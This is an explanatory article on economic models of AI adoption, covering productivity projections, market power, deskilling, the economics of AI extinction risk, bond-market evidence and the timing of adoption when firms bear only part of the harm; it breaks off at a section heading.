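# Economic models of AI adoption with market concentration and human deskilling

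## How economists project the effects of AI

Economic models of AI adoption calculate how output, wages and employment change as people and firms hand parts of their work to AI systems. Academic economists, banks, consultancies and AI companies have published such calculations. Their projections for the years around 2030 range from a gain that would barely show in national statistics to unprecedented growth. Each projection follows from stated assumptions, and its reliability depends on theirs.

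Nearly all of these models start from the tasks AI can do and the money it saves on them. They seldom consider that a handful of companies supply the most capable AI systems, though the number of competitors can affect both what customers pay and how much care developers take. They also seldom consider that people who rely on AI may lose the ability to do the work without it, which economists call deskilling. Market concentration and deskilling both bear on whether competition leads markets to give too little weight to the long-run risks of AI.

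### Work as a bundle of tasks

The task-based model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to one such model, uses a nurse as an example. AI may chart a patient's vital signs on its own, which economists call automation. It may help the nurse draft discharge instructions faster, which they call augmentation. It cannot bathe a patient. In the model, firms compare what a person and a machine would each cost for a task and choose the cheaper. The adoption rate is the share of tasks, or of working time, that people and firms give to AI.

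Economists use Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978, to estimate how savings on single tasks affect the whole economy. When the cost of one activity falls a little, the economy's total productivity rises by the percentage fall multiplied by the activity's share of all spending. Suppose a country spends $100 billion a year on everything it produces, including $4 billion on writing up medical notes, and AI cuts the cost of a note by 25 percent. The same notes now cost $3 billion, which frees $1 billion worth of labour and equipment for other uses, so total output can rise by about 1 percent (0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01). If doctors use AI for only half of the notes, the gain is half a percent. The gain is the same whether AI writes the note alone or helps the doctor write it, as long as the cost falls by the same amount.

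This approximation works best for small changes. Once AI makes notes very cheap, they shrink as a share of spending, and further savings on them are worth less. The work that AI cannot do then limits output, which economists call a bottleneck or a Baumol effect. The theorem also requires an efficient economy, in which prices reflect each activity's full cost to society. Market power and harm to third parties violate that condition.

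### Acemoglu's projection and a tenfold disagreement

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated in 2024), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu put numbers into the formula, and later work uses his estimate as a reference point. He estimated that tasks AI could affect made up 20 percent of GDP and that firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23 percent of those within ten years, so the adoption rate would reach 4.6 percent. AI would save 27 percent of the labour cost of those tasks, and labour accounted for 53.5 percent of the value added in them. Multiplying these figures gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066. Total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, would therefore be 0.66 percent higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

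In the same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and arrived at 6.8 percent. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, compares the two sets of inputs, and most of the difference comes from adoption. Aghion and Bunel assumed that AI could affect 60 percent of the economy and that firms would use it in half of that, giving an adoption rate of 30 percent. This alone multiplies the result by 6.5. Their cost saving of 40 percent adds a factor of 1.5, and the labour share hardly matters. The two projections use the same economic theory but differ tenfold because they make different assumptions about how much AI will be able to do and how quickly firms will adopt it. Hulten's theorem doesn't determine either assumption.

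### GATE and labour that investment can multiply

*GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates the pace of automation from investment instead of taking it as an input. It was built by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. In the model, spending on chips, data centres and research produces "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Developers use some of it to train AI systems and the rest to run copies of them as "digital workers". The more they use for training, the larger the fraction of tasks the systems can do. Digital workers, human workers and capital then produce output, part of which pays for more chips. An imagined decision-maker, the social planner, chooses all saving and investment to maximise the value of people's consumption over time.

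In Acemoglu's formula, a task that AI takes over yields a single saving. The loop in *GATE* also opens the task to a workforce that grows as fast as the economy can build computers, so labour gradually stops being the scarce input. According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), world output grows by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. In the summary released with the model, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI puts growth during the years of automation at 2 to 20 times the historical average of about 3 percent. It advises readers to treat the outputs as a qualitative picture rather than precise predictions.

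With its default settings, the model projects growth of 23 percent in 2027, a figure Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. It also puts the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. They tried to make the results more moderate with three additions: developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers who never move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho interpret the investment gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is at least as good a reason to suspect that the model leaves out something investors can see, which Potlogea and Ho concede is possible.

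### The projections of 2026

The most detailed recent projection, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), keeps the task formula and adds capital, unemployment and research. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to one of the leading AI developers, published it in September. It offers three scenarios for the United States in 2030 without assigning them probabilities. The comparison below shows its inputs alongside the earlier ones. The definitions differ slightly, and the savings for the three scenarios are converted from the logarithms in the original.

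| Projection | Tasks AI can affect | Share of those done with AI | Saving per task | Labour share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
| Same, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years |
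| Same, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years |

Compared with an economy without AI, GDP is 1.6, 8.3 and 32 percent higher in the three scenarios. GDP rises considerably more than total factor productivity (TFP) because firms must acquire machines and computing capacity to perform the tasks they automate. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock ends up about 14 percent larger. Because capital earns 40 percent of income, this raises GDP by a little over 5 percentage points, in addition to the 3 or so from TFP. Automation also moves income from workers to owners of capital. In the extreme scenario, where GDP grows by 15 percent a year in 2030, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

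Even that scenario is much milder than *GATE*'s, although bottlenecks between tasks are similarly strong in both models. Economists measure the strength of bottlenecks by the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily buyers replace one task with another when relative prices change. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, and *GATE*'s default corresponds to about 0.6 in the usual formula. The gap comes from other assumptions. *GATE* assumes that every task eventually becomes automatable and that a planner can redirect a fifth or more of world output to AI at once. Korinek and colleagues confine AI to cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of American workers. They also make additional capital progressively more expensive and end their projections at 2030.

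Data collected so far cannot show which scenario is right. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appeared small as of about mid-2026. All three scenarios imply a small effect at that date because they start from the same estimate: AI affects 14 percent of tasks, and people use it on 10 percent of the occasions when they perform those tasks. Under the formula, this gives a cumulative productivity gain of between 0.25 and 0.4 percent, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of other causes of growth. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios arises after 2027.

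Economists expect growth well below explosive rates. In March 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reported a median expectation of 2.5 percent annual growth in US GDP, compared with official and private baselines of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. The median was the same among academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. According to the survey's summary, economists gave a 14 percent chance to a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and even then experts expected growth of about 4 percent.

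In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening and doubt only that output will follow quickly. They take growth of 4 to 5 percent a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They advise thinking in levels. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, while one that becomes ten times as rich in that time grows by 16.6 percent a year. They argue that double-digit growth needs several conditions to hold at once: automation must spread fast through the whole economy, people must keep spending heavily on what AI produces, firms must find buyers and invest, and AI must speed up research itself. Nothing in growth theory rules this out, but users of the growth formula can miss how demanding the combination is because each input looks modest on its own.

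### What the standard form takes for granted

Although these projections disagree, they all assume that customers get AI at cost, human skill stays constant, and nobody outside the transaction suffers harm.

Korinek and colleagues explicitly assume competitive markets, in which each task sells at its unit cost. *GATE* uses a social planner instead of a market to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures", and lists the omission among its significant limitations. In actual markets, a seller with few rivals can charge more than cost. The markup is the price divided by the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose a person does a task for $1 and AI can do it for 60 cents. Sold at cost, AI saves the buyer 40 percent. A markup of 1.25 raises the price to 75 cents, which cuts the buyer's saving to 25 percent and gives the seller 15 cents of profit. If AI's cost were 85 cents,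 the same markup would raise the price to $1.06. The buyer would then keep the human worker, and the economy would forgo the saving altogether. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that leaving out market power may make *GATE*'s projected growth too fast.

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. Four firms with equal shares give an HHI of 0.25, and a monopoly gives 1. If one of four firms holds 70 percent of sales and the others hold 10 percent each, the HHI is 0.52. Economists have models that relate concentration to markups, but the projections above include neither a concentration measure nor markups.

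The standard models leave out human skill, though they already contain stocks that depreciate, or lose a fixed fraction of their value each period unless they are replenished. Machinery worth $100 million that loses 5 percent a year is worth about $60 million after ten years without investment. Investing $5 million a year keeps it at $100 million. If the owner halves that investment, the value falls gradually towards a new steady state of $50 million, where investment again matches depreciation. Korinek and colleagues also use a 5 percent rate for capital, and in *GATE* both machinery and computers depreciate.

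In these models, workers' ability does not decline when they stop practising. *GATE* assumes a labour force that grows at a constant rate, regardless of what work people do. Korinek and colleagues recognise that skills tie people to their occupations and slow the search for a new one, but in their model someone who relies on AI every day until 2030 is as capable without it at the end as at the beginning. Skill could be modelled with the same equation as machinery, with practice in place of investment, and a few researchers have done this. The distinction between automation and augmentation, which drops out of Hulten's formula, would then matter a good deal, because it affects how much practice workers still get.

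An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on others and that the decision-maker does not count. If a firm saves $100,000 a year with an AI tool that exposes its customers to $30,000 a year in fraud, the firm gains $100,000 but society gains only $70,000. The standard formula uses the larger figure. *GATE* has an optional setting for a beneficial externality, in which developers do too little research because some of the benefit goes to other developers, but it has no setting for harm. Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risks among the forces they omit. Moll and Imas come closest to including harm, because one of their conditions for double-digit growth is that AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.

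Projecting rare disasters requires two more quantities, the hazard and the discount rate. A hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a year adds up to a 39 percent chance over fifty years. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a decision-maker reduces the weight of later gains and losses. At 5 percent, a loss of $100 fifty years from now counts as about $9 today, and at 1 percent it counts as $61. A short horizon has a similar effect to a high discount rate. Over the four years to the end of 2030, the same 1 percent hazard amounts to a chance of about 4 percent, so a projection that stops there leaves out nearly all of the fifty-year risk.

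## What it means for a market to underweight a long-run risk

A market underweights a risk when firms and investors do less to prevent it than they would if they counted all the harm, at its true probability and at a discount rate appropriate for society. People who say this about AI may mean any of four problems: decision-makers may discount the future more than society should, the harm may fall on others, a firm can lose no more than its own value however much damage it does, or investors may misjudge the danger. Each problem can occur without the others, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

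### Four faults, one at a time

Heavy discounting can lead a firm to neglect a long-run risk even when the firm alone would bear the loss. Suppose a company knows that a flaw in its software will cost it $100 million in thirty years, and that it will be able to pay the full amount. Repairing the flaw today costs $20 million. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the present value of the loss is only $5.7 million (100 ÷ 1.10³⁰), so the company leaves the flaw alone. At 2 percent, the present value is $55 million, and the repair is well worth making.

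Companies often demand returns of around 10 percent because their profits are uncertain and shareholders want compensation for the risk. That rate makes sense for a risky investment, but a company that uses it to discount a loss that is certain to happen will do too little to prevent it. Managers who expect to leave before the loss arrives may discount it even more.

A company may neglect a risk even at a discount rate of zero if the harm falls on other people. Suppose a company worth $10 billion sells a voice-cloning tool and knows that criminals will use it next month to steal $100 million from people who have never dealt with the company. A $5 million safeguard would prevent the thefts. The victims cannot trace the fraud back to the tool, so no court will make the company pay, and it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

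Suppose the law makes companies pay for every harm they cause. A company worth $1 billion runs a system that has a 1 percent chance of doing $50 billion of damage this year. The expected damage is $500 million, but the company's expected payment is $10 million, because bankruptcy ends its obligations. It would turn down a $100 million safeguard that removed the risk. Stricter liability would not change that decision, since the company would already lose everything it has, but a requirement to carry insurance might. Liability could not work for human extinction, however wealthy the company was, because no court or claimant would remain.

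An owner who is patient, solvent and the only person at risk can still underweight a risk because of wrong beliefs about it. If the chance of losing $100 million next year is 5 percent but the owner thinks it is 0.1 percent, the expected loss looks like $100,000 instead of $5 million. The owner then refuses a $1 million safeguard that was worth buying. Accurate information would be enough to correct this mistake.

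When these faults occur together, their effects multiply. A company that discounts at 10 percent a year and bears a fiftieth of the harm counts a $100 loss thirty years from now as 11 cents, while a society that discounts at 2 percent counts it as $55.

### How much risk a society should accept

Whether a market underweights a risk depends on how much risk a well-informed society would choose to run. Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked this out for a technology that speeds up growth but might end humanity. Society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. In each of those years consumption grows at rate g and humanity faces a hazard δ. After T years, consumption has multiplied by e^(gT) and the chance of having survived is e^(−δT). Society does best by stopping when

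v(c) = g ÷ δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is currently about 6. It rises as people get richer, because further purchases matter less to them and staying alive matters more.

With growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent a year, g ÷ δ is 10, so society should keep running the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. The time this takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (log utility), v rises slowly. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times as rich and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists also often assume a risk aversion of 2, under which well-being has an upper limit. Society then stops after 4.5 years, with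 57 percent more consumption and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the hazard is 2 percent a year, g ÷ δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so society should not use the AI at all under either assumption.

Jones calls these hazards "completely made up", and the result depends heavily on them, dropping from 40 years of use to none when they change. Society can also accept much larger risks if AI lengthens lives, because it is then risking years of life to gain more years.

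The discount rate and the size of the population cancel out of Jones's formula, since growth and extinction affect everybody from the same moment on. Even a perfectly patient society that counted every life might therefore take a substantial chance of extinction. AI developers are running such a risk, but this doesn't prove that they underweight it.

A later paper gives a benchmark that is easier to compare with behaviour. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks what share of income, s, people should spend on making it safer. At the best level of spending,

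s ÷ (1 − s) = η × p × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, p is the one-time chance of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, and yearly consumption is about $56,000 per person, so V is about 180. With p at 1 percent and η at only 0.01, the product of η, p and V is 0.018, or nearly 2 percent of GDP.

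In the full model, Jones assumed a 1 percent risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with other values, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Jones compares these figures with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

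The calculation counts only people alive today. Adding one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies far more government spending on catastrophic risks, without appealing to longtermism, the view that the welfare of distant generations should dominate such decisions. The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending, because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. Jones can only try a wide range of guesses.

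Jones's equation can also show how much each fault would matter. Raising the discount rate from about 1 to 10 percent a year, with the value of life kept at $10 million, lowers the best level of spending from 15.8 to about 6.5 percent of GDP. A firm that ignores harm to others counts only the fraction of the harm that falls on itself, called the internalised share. If that share is below about 24 percent, the firm's best choice is to spend nothing.

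AI developers would die in an extinction too, so they internalise a minute share of the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That comes to $500 million for a company with 5,000 employees and owners, and $34 trillion for 340 million Americans. Jones concludes that the labs' actions have huge externalities and that the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

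Believing a risk is a tenth of its true size has the same effect as bearing only a tenth of the harm, because the equation multiplies the two numbers. A company's safety budget therefore can't show whether the company underestimates the risk or bears too little of the harm. To test beliefs separately, economists have used long-term interest rates.

### Why both abundance and extinction should raise interest rates

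Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected AI to transform the world would push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. They start from a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

The real interest rate r depends on the rate ρ at which people discount the future, on expected growth in consumption g, and on σ, which measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consumption that rises or falls. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and want to borrow against their future wealth, so lenders can charge more. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, raising expected growth from 2 to 30 percent a year raises the real interest rate from 3 to 31 percent.

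Expecting extinction affects interest rates through ρ. In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish imagine someone who believes there is a 50 percent chance that humanity will be extinct next year and otherwise expects the same income as now. If this person borrows $10 at zero interest, the expected repayment is $5. Borrowing stays attractive until the interest rate reaches 100 percent.

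Some evidence supports both halves of the argument. Using forecasts from many countries, Chow and colleagues found that when expected ten-year growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the movement in rates. For mortality, they rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Evidence from the Cold War is harder to use because the blog post reports that people who feared nuclear war saved less, while the paper reports that they saved more.

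Chow and colleagues then calculated the interest rate implied by published forecasts of AI. They used a yearly chance of transformative AI that rises from 2 to 4 percent, followed by 30 percent growth in 85 percent of cases and extinction in the rest. The resulting thirty-year real rate was 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent in the same model without AI. A 50 percent chance of transformative AI within five years would add 13 percentage points. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was much further away than those forecasts suggested or investors were badly mistaken.

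The method is also limited as a gauge of danger. In their model, raising the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from 0 to 100 percent raises the predicted rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. A high rate would therefore indicate that investors expected an enormous change, but not whether they expected wealth or extinction.

The theory also has exceptions. A catastrophe that left people alive but poorer would tend to lower interest rates, because people would save to prepare for it. Greater uncertainty about future income can do the same. Rates also need not rise when people expect to become richer, if new products keep extra spending as valuable to them as it was before.

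### Bond yields around model releases

A direct test is to see how interest rates move when AI news arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines yields on US government bonds, the annual return a buyer earns by holding them to maturity. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

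Bond yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, measured from thirty trading days before a release. The decline lasted about six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

With so few dates, other news could produce such a pattern by chance. Andrews and Farboodi therefore drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and checked how often they gave a result as extreme as the real one. For windows of fifteen trading days on either side of a release, this happened about 4 percent of the time, after correcting for testing many kinds of bond. For thirty-day windows it happened 13 percent of the time, which is too often to rule out chance by the usual 5 percent standard.

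Sorting the releases by their effect on predictions at Metaculus, a forecasting website, shows a clearer pattern. For 17 of them, the median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, and yields fell significantly in both windows. For the other 13, the date moved later, and yields did not change significantly. A stricter test, which allows for one lab's release speeding up another's, confirms the decline only in the shorter window. The result remains significant when any single release is removed, but removing some combinations of two or three makes it insignificant.

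The Ramsey rule predicts that good news about AI will raise yields, but yields fell. In that kind of model, the fall implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme event, either extinction or such abundance that money loses its purpose, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that would add up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid progress in AI lowered investors' expectations by that much, and Andrews and Farboodi describe the model's assumptions as implausible.

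Yields could also fall while investors are optimistic about AI. If AI's profits go mainly to shareholders, the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer while the economy grows. If the profits go to wealthy households that save much of what they gain, the extra saving could push yields down. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) also questions whether falling yields mean lower growth expectations. It proposes that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. In that case, the cost of insuring against a US default should have fallen around the releases, but it barely moved.

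The direction of the effect also depends on the kind of AI model released. Björkegren's follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Theory doesn't settle the direction either. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca built an economic model in which the prospect of transformative AI raises interest rates well before the technology arrives. A year later he published another in which it can lower them. The bond data are fair evidence that investors pay attention to AI, but they can't show whether investors judge its risks correctly.

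### A bet that nobody can collect

Low interest rates would be stronger evidence about extinction if traders who foresaw it could profit from that knowledge. Traders can usually profit from what they foresee. A trader who expects a company to fail shorts its shares and makes money when everyone else finds out. The price can then reflect the failure in advance, even if only a few people see it coming.

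This mechanism fails when the risk is extinction. A trader who bets against thirty-year bonds profits only if other investors come to share the fear while markets are open and there is still time to spend the money. If AI kills everyone before most investors recognise the danger, the bet never pays. Prices would then reflect what investors will believe over the next few years, which may differ greatly from what will happen.

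Chow and colleagues reply that saving should change even if the market never corrects itself. People who expect to die soon gain by spending and borrowing more today, whatever anyone else comes to believe. If enough of them did so, interest rates would rise without anyone having to make a successful trade.

The reply is sound advice for an individual, but it makes the price much less reliable as evidence about the risk. A few well-informed traders with large funds can move a share price because each expects a profit, but a few people who stop saving for retirement can't move the interest rate of a whole economy. The owners of a large part of the world's wealth would have to change their saving habits. Low real rates are therefore reasonable evidence that most wealthy savers don't expect explosive growth or extinction soon, but much weaker evidence that anyone has studied the danger and found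 it small. The 1.6 percent rate also dates from a month after ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't reflect what investors have come to believe since.

Interest rates also respond too weakly to reveal some risks that would justify large spending. In the Ramsey rule, a yearly chance of extinction adds directly to ρ. The 1 percent risk over ten years in Jones's baseline would therefore raise real rates by only 0.1 percentage points, even if every investor fully believed in it. Yields moved by about that much around an average model release, and the thirty-year rate rose by two points during 2022, mostly because of inflation, war and central bank policy. Bond prices could fully reflect the risk without anyone noticing, even though spending 15.8 percent of GDP to reduce it is optimal in Jones's model.

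Bond prices also provide no evidence about harm to others or limited liability. Investors could estimate the hazard perfectly while developers ignored the part that falls on other people. Low government bond rates don't show that companies are patient either, since a company can borrow cheaply and still demand a 10 percent return from its own projects. Correct beliefs could even make the discounting problem worse. If investors adopted the AI forecasts that Chow and colleagues used and the real rate rose from 1.6 to 5.9 percent, the present value of a $100 loss in thirty years would fall from $62 to $18 for a firm discounting at that rate.

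## Adoption by firms that bear only part of the harm

Firms that ignore harm to others may adopt AI too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, compared the pace of adoption that firms would choose with the pace best for society. They treated AI as a technology that raises growth in every sector but may turn out to have disastrous uses.

### Why waiting can pay

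In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster eventually reveals this, and from then on the technology does more harm than good wherever it remains in use. Sectors go back to the old technology if they can, but some cannot. For example, schools may be unable to remove language models even after finding that students learn less with them.

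Every year without a disaster is good news. Acemoglu and Lensman start from a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous and assume that a dangerous one would take 20 years on average to cause its disaster. After 20 quiet years, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to 8 percent, and after 40 years to 3 percent. A sector should switch once its gain for the year exceeds the loss it risks that year:

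extra output > chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

Suppose that after a disaster, the new technology would do harm each year worth three times the sector's output. The new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, so after 20 years, switching would raise the sector's output by 13 percent. The chance of a disaster in that year is 0.42 percent, and half of all sectors would be stuck with the new technology. A stuck sector's loss would continue forever, and at a discount rate of 4 percent it is worth 211 years of the sector's current output. The expected loss is therefore 44 percent of a year's output (0.0042 × 0.5 × 211), which is more than the 13 percent gain, so the sector should wait. By year 35, the gain has grown to 23 percent and the expected loss has shrunk to about the same figure, so the sector should switch.

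Sectors that could do less damage should adopt AI first. If potential damages range evenly from one to five times output, about 3 percent of sectors should have switched by year 20, 29 percent by year 30 and all soon after year 40. Adoption accelerates because each halving of the suspected danger roughly doubles the maximum potential damage at which a sector should switch.

In this model, faster improvement in the new technology justifies starting adoption earlier but finishing it later. If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6, the first sectors should switch after about 9 years instead of 18, because the gains build up faster. Full adoption, however, should take almost 60 years instead of about 40, and from about year 22 onwards, fewer sectors should have switched than at the 2.6 percent rate.

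This happens because the damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. If a sector is stuck with harm that grows by 2.6 percent a year, the loss is worth 71 times the first year's harm. At 3.8 percent, it is worth 500 times the first year's harm. The benefits also extend further into the future, so delaying adoption by a few years gives up only a small part of them.

These figures are so far apart because 3.8 percent is close to the 4 percent discount rate. At growth of 4 percent or more, the benefits become infinite, so the model can't be applied to the double-digit growth in some AI projections. The result also requires damage to grow with capability. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman held the damage fixed and found that faster growth then calls for faster adoption. They consider growing damage the more natural assumption for many feared dangers of generative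 AI, which seems right for cyberattacks and disinformation.

### Why one tax for everyone falls short

Firms follow the same rule as society, but count only the harm they bear themselves. In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume each firm bears the square root of the harm its sector causes. The firm in the example above then counts 1.7 of the 3 units of harm and switches after about 27 years instead of 35. The whole economy finishes switching in about 30 years instead of about 40.

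Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Suppose AI on social media could do five units of damage, of which the platforms would bear one, while AI in accounting could do two units, of which accountants would bear one and a half. The platforms will adopt first because they would bear less damage than accountants would, even though accounting should go first because AI there is less dangerous overall.

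A tax on using the technology could correct this if each sector's rate equaled the expected damage its firms ignore. Setting those rates would require detailed knowledge of each sector's dangers. A single rate for all sectors would slow adoption but not change its order, so the platforms would still adopt the technology before the accountants, whatever the rate. A single rate can produce the best outcome only if the sectors that do the most damage also bear the most damage.

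Acemoglu and Lensman propose an alternative they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors with low potential damage may adopt freely, and the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some such sandbox is better than no regulation whenever firms bear less than the full damage. Combining it with a uniform tax generally works better than using either alone, because the sandbox corrects the order in which sectors adopt and the tax slows adoption.

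### Learning by waiting or by using

The case for delay assumes that society learns about a technology's harms at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers the opposite case, in which society discovers harm only through use. In his two-period model, wider adoption of AI in the first period makes society more likely to discover any harm before the second.

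Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is dangerous, harm of 2. The chance that it is dangerous is 60 percent, and outcomes in the second period count 0.9 times as much as those in the first. Adopting AI everywhere at once brings an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period (1 − 0.6 × 2), but it shows whether AI is dangerous. Society then abandons AI if it is dangerous and gains 1 in the second period if it is safe. The 40 percent chance of that gain is worth 0.36 today (0.4 × 1 × 0.9), which is more than the expected loss. A society that thinks AI is probably harmful should therefore still adopt it quickly, as long as it can reverse the decision.

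If adoption is irreversible, the same society should not adopt AI at all, because it would expect a loss of 0.2 in both periods. With a 50 percent chance of danger, it should adopt AI partially and watch what happens. It should adopt fully right away only if that chance is below about 34 percent.

Which assumption fits better depends on the harm. Developers can test before release whether a model helps people break into computer networks, but the effects of AI on schools or employment appear only once many people use it. Delay achieves little for the second kind of harm, but it helps with the first if someone uses the time for testing, so Gans recommends policies to ensure that this learning happens. If a harm is irreversible and appears only in use, a limited trial is the natural compromise.

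Learning through use also creates a benefit that firms ignore. A company that adopts early shows its competitors and regulators what goes wrong, and nobody pays it for the information. This alone would make firms adopt too slowly, but they also bear only part of the harm, which pushes them to adopt too fast. Neither paper measures which effect is larger.

### The layoff trap

Acemoglu and Lensman take each firm's share of the damage as given, whereas *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) derives it from the number of competitors. The harm in the latter model is lost sales, because workers who lose their jobs to AI spend less, and some of that spending would have gone to the industry that laid them off.

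An industry has N equal firms. A person performs a task for a wage of 1, and AI performs it for 0.6, so automating the task saves s = 0.4 before integration costs. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and each further task costs more to integrate. When a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, integrating the next one costs kα. With k = 1, the next task costs 0.1 to integrate when the firm has automated a tenth of its tasks, and 0.3 when it has automated three tenths.

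A displaced worker recovers 40 percent of the lost wage through a new job or government support, for a net loss of 60 percent. Workers spend half of their income on this industry's products, so each automated task costs the industry ℓ = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of a wage in sales. The N firms are equal and sell at the same price, so each loses ℓ/N.

A firm keeps automating until the saving on the next task equals its integration cost plus the firm's own loss of sales:

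s = kα + ℓ/N, which gives α = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

If the firms chose α together to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole loss and set α = (s − ℓ) ÷ k, which is 0.10 in the example. The table compares this with what the firms choose on their own. The last two columns show the change from an industry without AI, as a percentage of its original wage bill.

| Number of firms | Sales loss each firm counts, per task | Adoption rate | Profits | Workers' income |
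|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.5% | −6% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −1.5% | −18% |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.37 | −3.1% | −22% |

With three or ten firms, the owners end up poorer than if nobody had automated anything. Each firm can foresee this but automates anyway, because holding back would give up its own savings and still leave it exposed to the harm from its competitors' layoffs. Each firm's best adoption rate is therefore the same whatever the others do.

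The result reverses, and firms automate too little to maximise their joint profit, if displaced workers move to better-paid jobs. If their pay rises by 20 percent, each automated task adds 0.1 to the industry's sales. Ten competing firms then automate 41 percent of their tasks, although 50 percent would maximise their joint profit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this case is less likely because studies of past layoffs found large and lasting earnings losses.

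### Which policies change the decision

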